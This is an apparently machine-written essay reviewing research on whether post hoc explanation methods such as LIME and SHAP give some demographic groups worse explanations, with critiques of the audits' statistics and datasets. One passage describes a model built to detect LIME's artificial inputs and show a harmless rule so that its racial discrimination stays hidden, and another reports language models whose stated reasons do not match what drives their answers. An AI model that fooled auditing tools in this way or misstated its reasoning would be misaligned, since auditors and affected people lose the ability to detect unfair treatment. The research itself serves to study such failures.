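# Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues on unequal explanation quality across demographic groups

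## Explanations of model predictions, and why unequal quality matters

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction, produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. People want these explanations because many models that doctors, lenders and judges consult have too many parameters for anyone to follow, or belong to companies that keep their workings secret. An explanation usually lists a score for each feature, which is a single piece of information the model takes in about a case.

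Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying a loan and gives one applicant 35%. An explanation might assign −17.5 points to that applicant's existing debt and −7.5 points to late payments, which together make up the 25-point difference. The loan officer can then ask whether debt is a sensible reason for refusal, and the applicant knows what to work on first.

Methods differ in how they compute the scores. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores each feature by the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, across every possible order of adding the features. In the loan example, debt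 might lower the forecast by 20 points if it is added first and by 15 if it is added after late payments, for an average of 17.5. Gradient methods use the model's internals to score each feature by how much the output changes when that feature changes very slightly.

LIME's linear formula is a local surrogate model, a simple model that only has to imitate a complex one near a single case. A global surrogate, such as a small decision tree, imitates the complex model everywhere. Either kind can imitate badly, so researchers measure fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. They commonly report it as an average over a whole dataset. An average of 95% could mean 95% for every group, or 98% for a majority that makes up nine tenths of the data and 68% for everyone else.

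In *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), Jessica Dai, Sohini Upadhyay, Ulrich Aïvodji, Stephen Bach and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested whether six popular explanation methods work less well for some demographic groups than for others. They found differences in a minority of their tests. Lakkaraju is listed last, the position computer scientists usually reserve for the senior researcher. Lakkaraju holds posts in Harvard's business school and computer science department, and works on making models interpretable and fair and on the gap between AI research and regulation.

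In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Lakkaraju argues that a person should make the final decision about a medical treatment or a loan because someone has to be accountable for it. That person needs to know which factors led to a model's prediction in order to decide when to overrule it, especially when the model is good but still wrong in a significant number of cases. A flawed model can also lead to more bad decisions than one person could make, because a whole state or country can adopt it. The interview discusses people in general, and the 2022 paper adds a comparison between groups. If a person's ability to check a prediction depends on the quality of its explanation, that check will be less reliable for groups that receive worse explanations.

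### Revealing unfairness, equal quality, equal content

"Fair explanations" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One question is whether an explanation reveals that the model is unfair. Lakkaraju's tutorial slides, *Explainable Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that predicts illness using colds and coughs for men, but using whether the patient's ID number is above 200 for women. A user who sees this concludes that the model's predictions for women deserve no trust, so an excellent explanation has exposed a terrible model. An explanation can also conceal unfairness. The same slides describe how someone could arrange this on purpose by building a model that decides by race for real applicants but switches to a harmless rule whenever the input looks like one of the artificial copies that LIME generates, so that LIME's explanation shows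 the harmless rule.

Dai and colleagues ask whether the explanation method works equally well for every group. They explicitly distinguish this from whether an explanation portrays the model's fairness correctly. A perfectly fair model can have worse explanations for women, for instance if its behaviour around women's cases is harder to approximate with a straight line.

The remaining sense concerns the content of explanations. Popoola and Sheppard's May 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines an explanation method as fair if the distribution of explanations is the same across protected groups for people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but the explanation for one penalizes debt more heavily and the explanation for the other rewards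 income more generously.

Equal quality and equal content can conflict. If a model penalizes debt more heavily in one group, accurate explanations must differ for that group, so they can be equal in quality but not in content. A method that gave everyone the same list of scores would make content equal, but the list would be wrong for at least one group. Popoola and Sheppard treat measures of explanation quality as partial versions of their definition, which seems right only where the model treats similar people similarly. Where it doesn't, users need explanations that differ in order to detect the unequal treatment.

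### From a misleading explanation to a wrong diagnosis

Dai and colleagues illustrate the harm with a doctor who sees accurate explanations of a model's predictions for men and misleading ones for women.

When the patient is a man, the check works as intended. The model predicts an illness, the explanation lists the features behind the prediction, and the doctor compares the list with medical knowledge of the illness. The doctor accepts the prediction if the model relied on fever and cough, and overrules it if the model relied on an ID number.

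The same check can fail in two ways when the patient is a woman. The doctor may reject a correct prediction because the explanation points to something irrelevant, even though the model detected a real illness from her symptoms. The doctor may also accept a wrong prediction because the explanation lists plausible symptoms when the model actually relied on something irrelevant. Over many patients, women end up with more wrong diagnoses than men even if the model itself is equally accurate for both, so an audit of its predictions would not reveal the problem.

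All of this requires a doctor whose trust depends on the quality of the explanation. A doctor who ignores explanations, or who accepts any prediction that comes with one, will treat men and women the same however bad the explanations are. There is some evidence that people lean towards accepting any prediction that comes with an explanation. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw explanations from a bad model became more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. They also cite Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that the explanations people rate as most useful are also the ones they trust incorrectly.

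Lakkaraju told AI2050 that doctors who see a large language model's stated reasons for a diagnosis tend to find them convincing and say they would have used the same features. But she said that when researchers change the values of those features, the model's answer stays the same.

These findings make it quite plausible that a misleading explanation could persuade the doctor in the example. But they also cast doubt on how much the accurate explanations protect the men.

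### What an auditor can miss

Explanations also matter to outside auditors. Auditors often start with the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share that receives a positive prediction. An auditor who can see only a surrogate might compute the surrogate's gap and hope that it matches the model's. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the exact difference between the two gaps.

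For each person, take the surrogate's output minus the model's output and call it the residual. The surrogate's output is then the model's output plus the residual. Average this within group A and within group B, and subtract one average from the other:

surrogate's parity gap = model's parity gap + (mean residual in A − mean residual in B)

Suppose the model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, while the surrogate approves 45% and 40%.

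| | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| Group B | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| A minus B | 20 points | 5 points | −15 points |

The surrogate shows a gap of 5 points when the model's gap is 20, and the missing 15 points are the difference between the two groups' residuals. The surrogate can still match the model well overall, agreeing with it in 92.5% of cases if the groups are the same size and the errors within each group all run in one direction.

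The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any model and any data. The team also checked it on real surrogates and found an exact match, as the algebra guarantees. However, residuals have a sign and can cancel out. The more common measure of a fidelity gap, the difference between groups in how often the surrogate agrees with the model, is therefore a different quantity, and an auditor who relies on it can reach the wrong conclusion.

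Suppose that a surrogate for the same model wrongly rejects 5% of group A and wrongly approves 5% of group B. It agrees with the model 95% of the time in both groups, so there is no fidelity gap, but its approval rates are 45% and 35%, which shrinks the parity gap from 20 points to 10. Suppose that a second surrogate makes no errors in group B, but wrongly approves 5% of group A and wrongly rejects another 5%. It agrees with the model 90% of the time in group A and 100% in group B, yet the parity gap is still 20 points. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns the mean difference between the two outputs, not the mean absolute difference. This is probably the most practical detail in the proof for auditors, who need to compare signed errors because equal agreement across groups doesn't guarantee that a surrogate preserves the model's parity gap.

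The theorem also covers a fairly narrow situation. Anyone who has the model's own predictions can compute its parity gap directly, without a surrogate. A doctor or loan officer who reads a list of feature scores is not computing a parity gap.

### A simulated admissions officer

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated law school admissions to test whether unequal explanations would lead to unequal decisions. In the simulation, an admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. The officer knows nothing about applicants' demographics and admits them based only on how likely they seem to pass. They compared men with women because both groups pass the bar at equal rates in the data.

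They held average fidelity at 85% and moved the two sexes apart, from no gap to a gap of 15 points on either side of the average. At the far end, one sex gets explanations with 100% fidelity and the other gets 70%. Four probabilities stand in for the officer's judgement. They give the chance of a correct decision in each situation:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.81% | 90% |
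| Model is wrong | 64.97% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people used LIME to help them judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Lakkaraju's team set the figures for poor explanations by judgement. They reasoned that a poor explanation could lead the officer to doubt a correct prediction, but also to notice a wrong one.

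Larger fidelity gaps produced larger gaps in decision accuracy. More than 60,000 people apply to US law schools in a typical year, and the team estimated that over 200 wrong decisions would be due solely to the unfairness of the explanations.

The four probabilities largely determine this result. A poor explanation lowers the officer's accuracy by 2.8 points when the model is right and raises it by 3 points when the model is wrong, so on balance it does harm whenever the model is right more than about 52% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, for example, the officer decides correctly for 91.4% of applicants in the group with perfect explanations and 90.7% in the group at 70% fidelity. With 30,000 applicants of each sex, that difference of about three quarters of a point comes to about 225 decisions, which fits the team's figure.

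Average fidelity stays at 85% throughout, so if the groups are equal in size and the model is equally accurate for both, every extra mistake in one group is matched by one fewer in the other. The gap moves mistakes from one sex to the other, which is still unfair, but it doesn't add 200 wrong decisions to the total. The largest effect also depends on a fidelity gap of 15 points, and the largest gap between the sexes that the team measured on real data was about 7.

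The simulation involved no real admissions officers, as Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge making "strong assumptions", which include treating every low-fidelity explanation as a poor one and applying numbers from beer reviews to admissions. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved, spoke of "initial evidence" in MIT CSAIL's *In bias we trust?*. Even that may be a little generous, because half of the officer's behaviour is an educated guess. The simulation is better read as an estimate of how big the harm would be if the guess were right, and on those numbers it would be small for each applicant.

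A direct test would give real doctors or officers explanations whose quality differs by group and compare their decisions. Both Dai and colleagues and Balagopalan and colleagues called for studies with people. The beer-review experiment isn't such a test, since it supplied a single set of probabilities for everybody.

Popoola and Sheppard also hold that people in every group should be equally able to understand an explanation, contest it and act on it, and they write that no existing metric measures this. In the doctor example, the doctor reads the explanation, but the group that matters is the patient's. When a bank sends its reasons to a refused applicant, the applicant is both the reader and the subject, and an explanation with perfect fidelity could still be much less useful to some applicants than to others.

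### Legal duties to explain

Lakkaraju's motivation is partly legal. In the interview with AI2050, Lakkaraju says that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's AI Act and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document, all mention a right to explanation in some form. Lakkaraju adds that the technical tools to deliver it don't yet exist. Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and are based on the output of a high-risk AI system. US credit law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Neither provision separately requires explanations to be equally good across groups. Someone who received a worse explanation because of sex or race would probably have to rely on general bans on discrimination, and would first need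 a way to show that the explanations differed in quality.

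## The 2022 audit of six explanation methods

An auditor needs a measure of explanation quality to show that one group receives worse explanations than another. Balagopalan and colleagues counted how often a surrogate agrees with the model, but gradient methods don't produce a surrogate. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* instead scores the list of features each method produces, so the same measures apply to every method in the audit.

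### Five measures of quality

Here x is a person's features, f(x) is the model's prediction, and e(x) is the explanation's list of feature scores. The top k features are the k with the largest scores, ignoring sign. Dai and colleagues set k to 5.

Ground truth fidelity is the overlap between the explanation's top features and the ones that really matter most to the model:

ground truth fidelity = (number of features in both the explanation's top k and the true top k) / k

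An explanation that includes four of the five correct features scores 0.8. The measure requires a known true ranking of the features, so the team used it only for logistic regression, where the model's weights provide that ranking. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

A neural network has no such weights to read off. Prediction gap fidelity avoids the problem by leaving the top k features alone and adding random noise to all the others:

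prediction gap = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over many noisy copies x′

If the explanation has identified the features that matter, adding noise to the others should barely change the prediction, so a small gap means high fidelity.

The other measures concern the explanation itself:

instability = average distance between e(x) and e(x′), where x′ is a slightly altered copy of x

inconsistency = average distance between the scores from repeated runs on the same x

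complexity = number of features that e(x) marks as important

Low complexity is the same thing as high sparsity. For each measure, the team averaged the values within each group and compared the averages.

A disparity means something different for each measure. If ground truth fidelity is lower for women, the explanations give women the wrong reasons more often. If the prediction gap is larger for women, the features their explanations leave out have more influence on their predictions. If women's explanations are less stable, two women with nearly identical finances can receive quite different reasons for a refusal. If women's explanations are less consistent, a bank that reran the method could give the same woman a new list of reasons, which would make either list hard to contest.

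Unequal sparsity is less clearly a problem. A longer list of features is harder to use, so a group that always receives longer lists is at a disadvantage. But Dai and colleagues accept that unequal sparsity may accurately reflect the model. If a model uses nine features for women and four for men, cutting the women's lists to four would equalize sparsity but make their explanations less accurate.

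### Three datasets, two models, six methods

The team used three datasets common in fairness research. They compared the sexes in German Credit, which covers loans from a German bank, and Student Performance, which covers the grades of secondary-school pupils. They compared racial groups in COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each dataset.

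They then explained the predictions with six methods. LIME and SHAP work as described earlier. MAPLE also fits a linear formula around a single case, but it identifies similar cases using a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The other three are gradient methods. Vanilla Gradients takes the slopes of the model's output at the case. SmoothGrad averages those slopes over many noisy copies of the case, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a straight path from a neutral reference input to the case.

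Six methods, two models and three datasets make 36 combinations. The team ran four of the measures on all 36 and ground truth fidelity on the 18 that involve logistic regression, for a total of 162 tests. They repeated each measurement on five random splits of the data, which gave five averages per group. They then compared the two groups' averages with a Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the values and so does not assume a particular distribution. The team counted a p-value below 0.05 as a disparity.

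### Disparities in 30 of 162 tests

| Measure | Tests | Disparities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap fidelity | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| Sparsity | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| Stability | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| Ground truth fidelity | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Consistency | 36 | 1 | 3% |
| All | 162 | 30 | 18.5% |

At least one disparity appeared in 20 of the 36 combinations. Each method went through 27 tests. Integrated Gradients had the highest rate, with disparities in nine tests (33.3%), followed by SHAP with eight (29.6%). MAPLE had the lowest, with one (3.7%).

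Dai and colleagues found that disparities were more likely with complex, highly nonlinear models and with certain explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. Seven of the 11 prediction gap disparities were on neural networks and four were on logistic regression, but 11 tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads 27% of the time. The paper's text also gives the neural network share of stability disparities as 80%, while its table of stability results shows three out of five, or 60%.

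The evidence on methods is a bit stronger, since nine disparities against one is a large difference. The order at the top means little, though. The text reports 11 sparsity disparities, but the sparsity table contains 12 p-values below 0.05. The one left out is 0.016, for SHAP on the Student Performance logistic regression. Including it would bring the total number of disparities to 31 and tie SHAP with Integrated Gradients. Later audits rank the methods differently.

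MAPLE's single disparity isn't a recommendation either. A method that explains everyone's predictions equally badly would also pass a test of this kind.

### What five values per group can establish

There are 252 ways to split ten values into two groups of five. In the most extreme result, every value in one group is above every value in the other, which happens in two of those splits. The smallest p-value the test can produce is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008. The next possible values are 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056, so a result below 0.05 has to be 0.032 or lower. This happens by chance 3.2% of the time.

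Out of 162 tests, chance alone would produce about five disparities at that rate, or eight at the full 5%. The team found 30, so luck is unlikely to explain them all if the test's assumptions hold. By the same reasoning, chance would produce at least one disparity in five to seven of the 36 combinations, but the team found disparities in 20.

The paper reports no correction for running so many tests. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0003. The smallest possible p-value is 25 times larger, so no result could have passed. Nobody can therefore be confident that a particular disparity, such as the one for SHAP on Student Performance, isn't a false alarm.

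A more serious problem is that the five splits reuse the same people. If the borrowers in German Credit were divided into two groups by coin toss, the groups would still differ slightly by chance, and because every split draws on the same 1,000 borrowers, the same difference would tend to recur across splits. The Mann–Whitney test treats the five values as independent, so each recurrence counts as new evidence. If each split tests the explanations on a random fifth of the people and the model hardly changes between splits, a rough calculation puts the false alarm rate near 12%, which means chance would account for about 20 disparities instead of five.

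However, each pair of group values comes from the same data split and the same model, so the two values probably rise and fall together, and a test that ignores the pairing will miss some real differences. The usual test for paired values, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, could never have found a disparity with only five pairs, because its smallest possible p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06. More splits would have fixed that, but would not have added any new people to the data.

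The audit gives decent evidence that some group differences persist when the same data is reshuffled, but much weaker evidence that they would appear among new borrowers, pupils or defendants. The 132 tests that showed no disparity don't establish equal quality either, since a real difference can easily go undetected with five noisy values per group.

The p-values also don't show how large the difference is or which group is worse off, which a regulator would probably ask first. A p-value of 0.008 means only that the two sets of five values don't overlap. They could be a thousandth apart or a third apart, and either group could have the better explanations. OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanation methods, reports the absolute difference between the majority and minority groups, which shows how large the difference is but not which group is worse off.

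### The missing sex variable in German Credit

Twelve of the 30 disparities come from German Credit, where the audit compares women with men even though the dataset doesn't record who is a woman.

German Credit stores sex and marital status in a single code. The original documentation assigned each code to one sex, and researchers used it to split the borrowers by sex. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), for example, counts 310 women and 690 men. But the documentation was wrong. In the corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, describes experiments that extract sex from German Credit as "noisy at best".

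The 12 disparities could still be real differences between two sets of borrowers, but those sets mix sex with marital status, so the disparities can't support a claim about women. Without German Credit, the audit has 18 disparities in 108 tests, or 16.7%, so the overall rate hardly depends on that dataset.

COMPAS also has well-known faults. Its outcome variable records whether a defendant was arrested again, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. This matters less here than in a study of whether the model is fair, because fidelity measures only how well an explanation matches the model. But the survey's broader advice to be sceptical of claims of real-world significance based on these popular datasets still applies, because the audit uses two of the three most popular.

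### Whether a fidelity disparity always implicates the method

Dai and colleagues argue that a disparity in fidelity, unlike one in sparsity, always indicates a problem with the explanation method. The idea is appealing because a faithful explanation should describe how a model treats women, however strange that treatment is. On this view, if explanations are less faithful for women, the method must be at fault.

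The argument works if fidelity means naming the right features, but not if it means the prediction gap, and logistic regression is enough to show why.

Logistic regression adds up the weighted features to get a total z, then converts z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the prediction is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%, so a small change in z moves a 50% prediction about five times as far as a 95% one. If noise in the less important features raises z by 0.2, a prediction of 50% rises by about 5 points and a prediction of 95% by about 1.

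If the explanations identify the correct top five features for everyone, but one group's predictions cluster around 50% and the other's around 95%, the prediction gap will be about five times larger in the first group. By the paper's definition, this is a large disparity in fidelity, even though the explanations contain no errors.

Something like this probably happened in the audit. For logistic regression, Vanilla Gradients scores each feature by multiplying its weight by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The multiplier is the same for all of a person's features, so it doesn't change their order, and the top five always match the true top five. SmoothGrad averages such scores, which also preserves the order. On German Credit, both methods therefore have a p-value of 1.0 for ground truth fidelity, which shows no sign of a difference between the groups. But on the same model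 and data, both have a p-value of 0.032 for the prediction gap, which the paper counts as a disparity for each method.

The difference could come from the two groups' default rates. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* reports that 109 of the 310 borrowers labelled as women defaulted (35%), compared with 191 of the 690 labelled as men (28%). A reasonably accurate model would therefore tend to make predictions closer to 50% for borrowers labelled as women. At those two average rates, the slopes are 0.228 and 0.200, a difference of 14%. That is small, but the Mann–Whitney test depends on how consistently a difference appears, not on its size.

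The measure can reasonably be defended, because when a prediction is close to 50%, features outside the top five can tip the decision, and a list of five leaves out more of what matters to that person. But if the noise is equally strong for every feature, no other list of five would do better under logistic regression, so replacing the explanation method would not close the gap. An auditor could separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of predictions being close to 50% by measuring the change in z instead of the change in probability, or by comparing each gap with the smallest one that any five features could achieve.

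Rahnama's later critique, *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (2023), raises the same difficulty for explanation research in general. It argues that tests which alter the input can't distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. In one example, LIME correctly marks a bird's body as the important part of a photograph. When the tester blanks out the body, the model still predicts "bird", so LIME scores lower because of the model's odd behaviour. Stability measures have the same weakness. Near the boundary between approval and refusal, a small change in the input can sharply change a model's output, and an accurate explanation may have to change with it. If one group has more people near that boundary, its explanations will be less stable even when the method works correctly.

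Ground truth fidelity avoids this problem, but Rahnama objects that the weights of a logistic regression are the same for everyone, so they describe the model as a whole and not any single prediction. Rahnama proposes multiplying each weight by the person's own value for that feature. Late payments may carry a large weight, for instance, but they contribute nothing to the total for an applicant who has never paid late. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also take a person's values into account, so they can score lower for leaving late payments out of that applicant's top five features. If such applicants are more common in one group, a disparity could appear even though both methods work as intended.

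These objections apply to some of the 30 disparities more than others. Eleven concern sparsity, which Dai and colleagues say may reflect the model. Another 11 concern the prediction gap, and the slope could have contributed to any of them. That includes the seven on neural networks, because a network that outputs probabilities usually flattens out near 0% and 100% in the same way. The remaining eight came from 90 tests, a rate of about 9%. At least 12 of those tests could not have found a disparity: six are consistency tests of Vanilla Gradients, which has no random step, and six are ground truth tests of Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad. Even so, eight is not far above the three to five that chance would produce under the test's own assumptions.

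The case that explanation methods themselves serve some groups worse is therefore considerably weaker than one might infer from the 18.5% figure. There is a stronger case that people in different groups get explanations of different quality, whatever the reason. A patient or borrower may not care much whether the method or the model is responsible, but anyone trying to fix the disparity needs to know, because a better explanation method would not remove one that comes from the model.

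### Questions the audit left open

Dai and colleagues did not test what causes the disparities. They left that to later research, along with possible remedies and how unequal explanations affect people's decisions. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) examined the causes for LIME, on the grounds that earlier work had focused on the output of explanation methods and not on why that output differs between groups.

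## Other audits, on tabular data and language models

Balagopalan and colleagues ran their audit at the same time as Dai's team. They studied only fidelity but reported it in percentage points, so their results show how large the differences between groups are.

Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, leaving group membership out of the training data. They then explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve to each feature and adds the curves together. They tested the explanations on a tenth of the data and repeated everything five times. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom the surrogate's yes-or-no prediction matched the model's.

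With LIME, the group with the lowest fidelity fell below the overall average by these amounts:

| Model predicts | People | Groups | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Two sexes | 6.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups | 21.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Two sexes | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
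| Reoffending | 6,150 | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |

The global surrogates showed a similar pattern. For the bar exam network, the worst-served group fell 13.5 points short with the additive model and 11.5 with the tree. On the other three datasets, no shortfall exceeded 1.5 points.

LIME's shortfalls were larger for the neural network than for logistic regression on all four datasets, probably because a linear formula suits logistic regression better. This result is stronger evidence than the 2022 paper offers for its claim that complex models produce more disparities.

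The team's significance test adds little. They tested whether the shortfalls are greater than zero, but a shortfall can't be negative, because the worst-served group can't be above average. Any five shortfalls above zero give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, even if people were assigned to groups at random.

The sizes of the gaps are more informative. Each recidivism test set contains about 615 people. If the surrogate agrees with the model for 90% of them, its agreement rates for two random groups would differ by about 2 points on average. The two racial groups differed by 2.4 points, so there may be no real gap. On the income data, the sexes differed by 20.6 points, while chance would produce a difference of about 1. The bar exam figure isn't quite comparable, because the worst of five groups is usually further from the average than the worse of two, especially if some groups are small.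 But this effect probably accounts for only a fraction of the 21 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues note that the worst-served group was not always the minority. The income data is an example. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. The shortfall of 6.9 is a third of the 20.6 gap, so the better-served group makes up a third of the data. The worse-served group is therefore the larger one, which in this dataset is men.

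Much of the gap between men and women depends on the 50% cut-off between yes and no. The team also computed AUROC, which here is the chance that the surrogate ranks a person the model predicts will earn over $50,000 above a person it predicts won't. AUROC differed by only 3 points between the sexes. LIME's surrogates apparently ranked men almost as well as women but more often put men on the wrong side of 50%. It isn't obvious that these errors make a list of feature scores much less useful.

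### Why SHAP has no fidelity gap in one audit

SHAP's fidelity gap was zero on every dataset, but in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* it had fidelity disparities in four of nine tests, more than any other method. Both results can be right because the teams measured different things.

SHAP's scores always add up to the difference between the average prediction and the person's own. In the earlier loan example, an average of 60%, minus 17.5 points for debt and 7.5 for late payments, gives the model's 35%. A surrogate that adds the scores to the average therefore reproduces the model's answer for everyone, and its fidelity is 100% in every group. This doesn't show that the scores are correct, because the total would still be 35% if SHAP swapped the two scores or assigned all 25 points to an irrelevant feature.

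Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether the explanation reproduces the prediction, but an explanation can do that and still name the wrong features. Dai's team checked whether it names the right ones, which matters more to a loan officer, who can already see the prediction and wants to know the reasons for it. SHAP's gap of zero also holds only when it uses every feature. When Balagopalan and colleagues gave it fewer, gaps appeared.

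### OpenXAI

Lakkaraju's group has since built group comparisons into its public benchmark, *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which compares group averages as the 2022 audit does. The published comparison uses the prediction gap and covers men and women in the income data and in German Credit, although German Credit doesn't record sex. It plots the two averages side by side to show which group is worse off.

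The most notable differences were on the income data, for SHAP and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the person's value for that feature. These two methods also did badly overall. For logistic regression on the income data, their prediction gaps averaged about 0.125, compared with 0.130 for random scores and about 0.065 for the other four methods. If women's gaps are 10% larger than men's under every method, a method with gaps twice as large will show twice the difference between women and men. Part of the apparent unfairness may therefore be low fidelity for everyone.

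### Sentences that differ only in gender

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended these audits to text. They trained five language models (BERT, TinyBERT, RoBERTa, FairBERTa and GPT-2) to sort sentences into two classes, then used six methods to score how much each word contributed to the classification. The models have between 14 million and 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

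Their main dataset, GECO, has 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words. For example, "She is cynically false about her childhood" is paired with the same sentence using "he" and "his". The model has to identify the gender of the whole sentence or, in another version, of its subject. The team also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs for a task in which the model decides whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. They turned the COMPAS records into text as well, but did not pair them.

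Four of the seven measures concern fidelity. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the team deletes the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency measures how much confidence remains when the team keeps only those words. Each also has a "soft" version that partly masks words instead of deleting them. Two more measure how concentrated the scores are on a few words, and the last measures stability.

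The team ran 5,040 tests, counting every combination of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed. They found a significant gender disparity in 72.4% of them, and one of "considerable effect size" in 54.8%.

The first figure is far above the 18.5% in the 2022 audit, partly because these tests are more sensitive. Each compares the scores of hundreds of individual sentences, whereas the earlier tests compared two sets of five averages. The second figure includes only disparities with a Cohen's d of at least 0.2, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Statisticians usually call 0.2 a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random sentence from the higher-scoring gender would score above a random sentence from the other gender 56% of the time.

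### When gender is the answer

Gender is the label the model has to predict in 2,940 of the 5,040 tests. The counts in the paper's tables show disparities in more than 80% of those tests and in about half of the others.

A model that predicts gender has to respond differently to "he" and "she", but its responses need not be symmetric. Suppose a model answers "male" if a sentence contains a male word and "female" otherwise. It will classify every GECO sentence correctly. Deleting "he" from a male sentence flips the answer, so an explanation that highlights "he" scores high on comprehensiveness. But deleting "she" from a female sentence changes nothing, so highlighting "she" scores zero, and no other choice of words would do better. This produces a large gender disparity that no explanation method could have avoided.

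Dhaini and colleagues tried to rule out biased training data as the cause. They trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, where every sentence appears once for each gender. More than 80% of the tests still showed a disparity, so the team concluded that the explanation methods contribute to it. However, the lopsided rule above is perfectly accurate on balanced data, so a model could easily learn it there. For a given model, different methods often favoured the same gender on the fidelity measures. The team took this as a sign that the direction of the disparity depends more on the model than on the method.

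RoBERTa's results on GECO are better evidence that the explanation methods are at fault. LIME and SHAP almost always produced gender disparities in how concentrated the scores were, while the gradient methods rarely did. The model and the sentences were the same, so the difference must come from the methods.

The team also suggests that larger models may have fewer disparities, because RoBERTa, the largest, had the fewest on COMPAS. But on that dataset, RoBERTa classified 0% of one class and 100% of the other correctly. It seems to have predicted the same class for everyone, leaving very little for the explanation methods to explain.

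### Which methods are most uneven

The audits seem to disagree about which methods are worst. The percentages below are the shares of tests that showed a disparity. Dhaini and colleagues counted only considerable disparities.

| Audit | Most uneven | Least uneven |
|---|---|---|
| *Fairness via Explanation Quality* | Integrated Gradients (33.3%), SHAP (29.6%) | MAPLE (3.7%) |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | LIME (up to 21.4 points) | SHAP (0 points) |
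| Agarwal and colleagues | Gradient × Input, SHAP | Not stated |
| Dhaini and colleagues | Integrated Gradients × Input (60%), SHAP (59%) | Integrated Gradients (49%) |

Integrated Gradients did worst in Dai and colleagues' 2022 audit and best in Dhaini and colleagues' 2025 audit, but the two results almost certainly come from different versions of the method. The plain version uses only the slopes along the path from the reference input to the case, while the other also multiplies them by the difference between those two inputs. Dhaini's team tested both, and the plain version did best. Dai's team used the software library Captum with its default settings, which include the multiplication, according to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page.

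The 2022 results support this. For a logistic regression, the plain version, without the multiplication, always finds the true top five features, as Vanilla Gradients does, so it could never show a disparity in ground truth fidelity. When Agarwal and colleagues switched the multiplication off, the method matched the true ranking perfectly on every dataset. But *Fairness via Explanation Quality* reports a p-value of 0.008 for the method on German Credit, and the method's p-values on all three datasets are almost identical to SHAP's.

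The version that did worst in 2022 also did worst in 2025, with SHAP close behind both times. The order is much the same without GECO. On the other two datasets, SHAP had disparities of any size in about 59% of tests, Integrated Gradients × Input in 55% and the plain version in 45%.

SHAP and the multiplied version both use a person's own feature values. This could explain their disparities and, as Rahnama's objection implies, is not necessarily a flaw.

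This doesn't explain all the results. In the 2025 audit, Gradient × Input did no worse than plain gradients (51.1% versus 51.3%). LIME had disparities in only 11.1% of tests in 2022 but considerable disparities in 57% in 2025. The 2025 rates are also within 11 percentage points of each other, so a bank would gain little by using that ranking to choose its explanation method.

### Explanations that language models write

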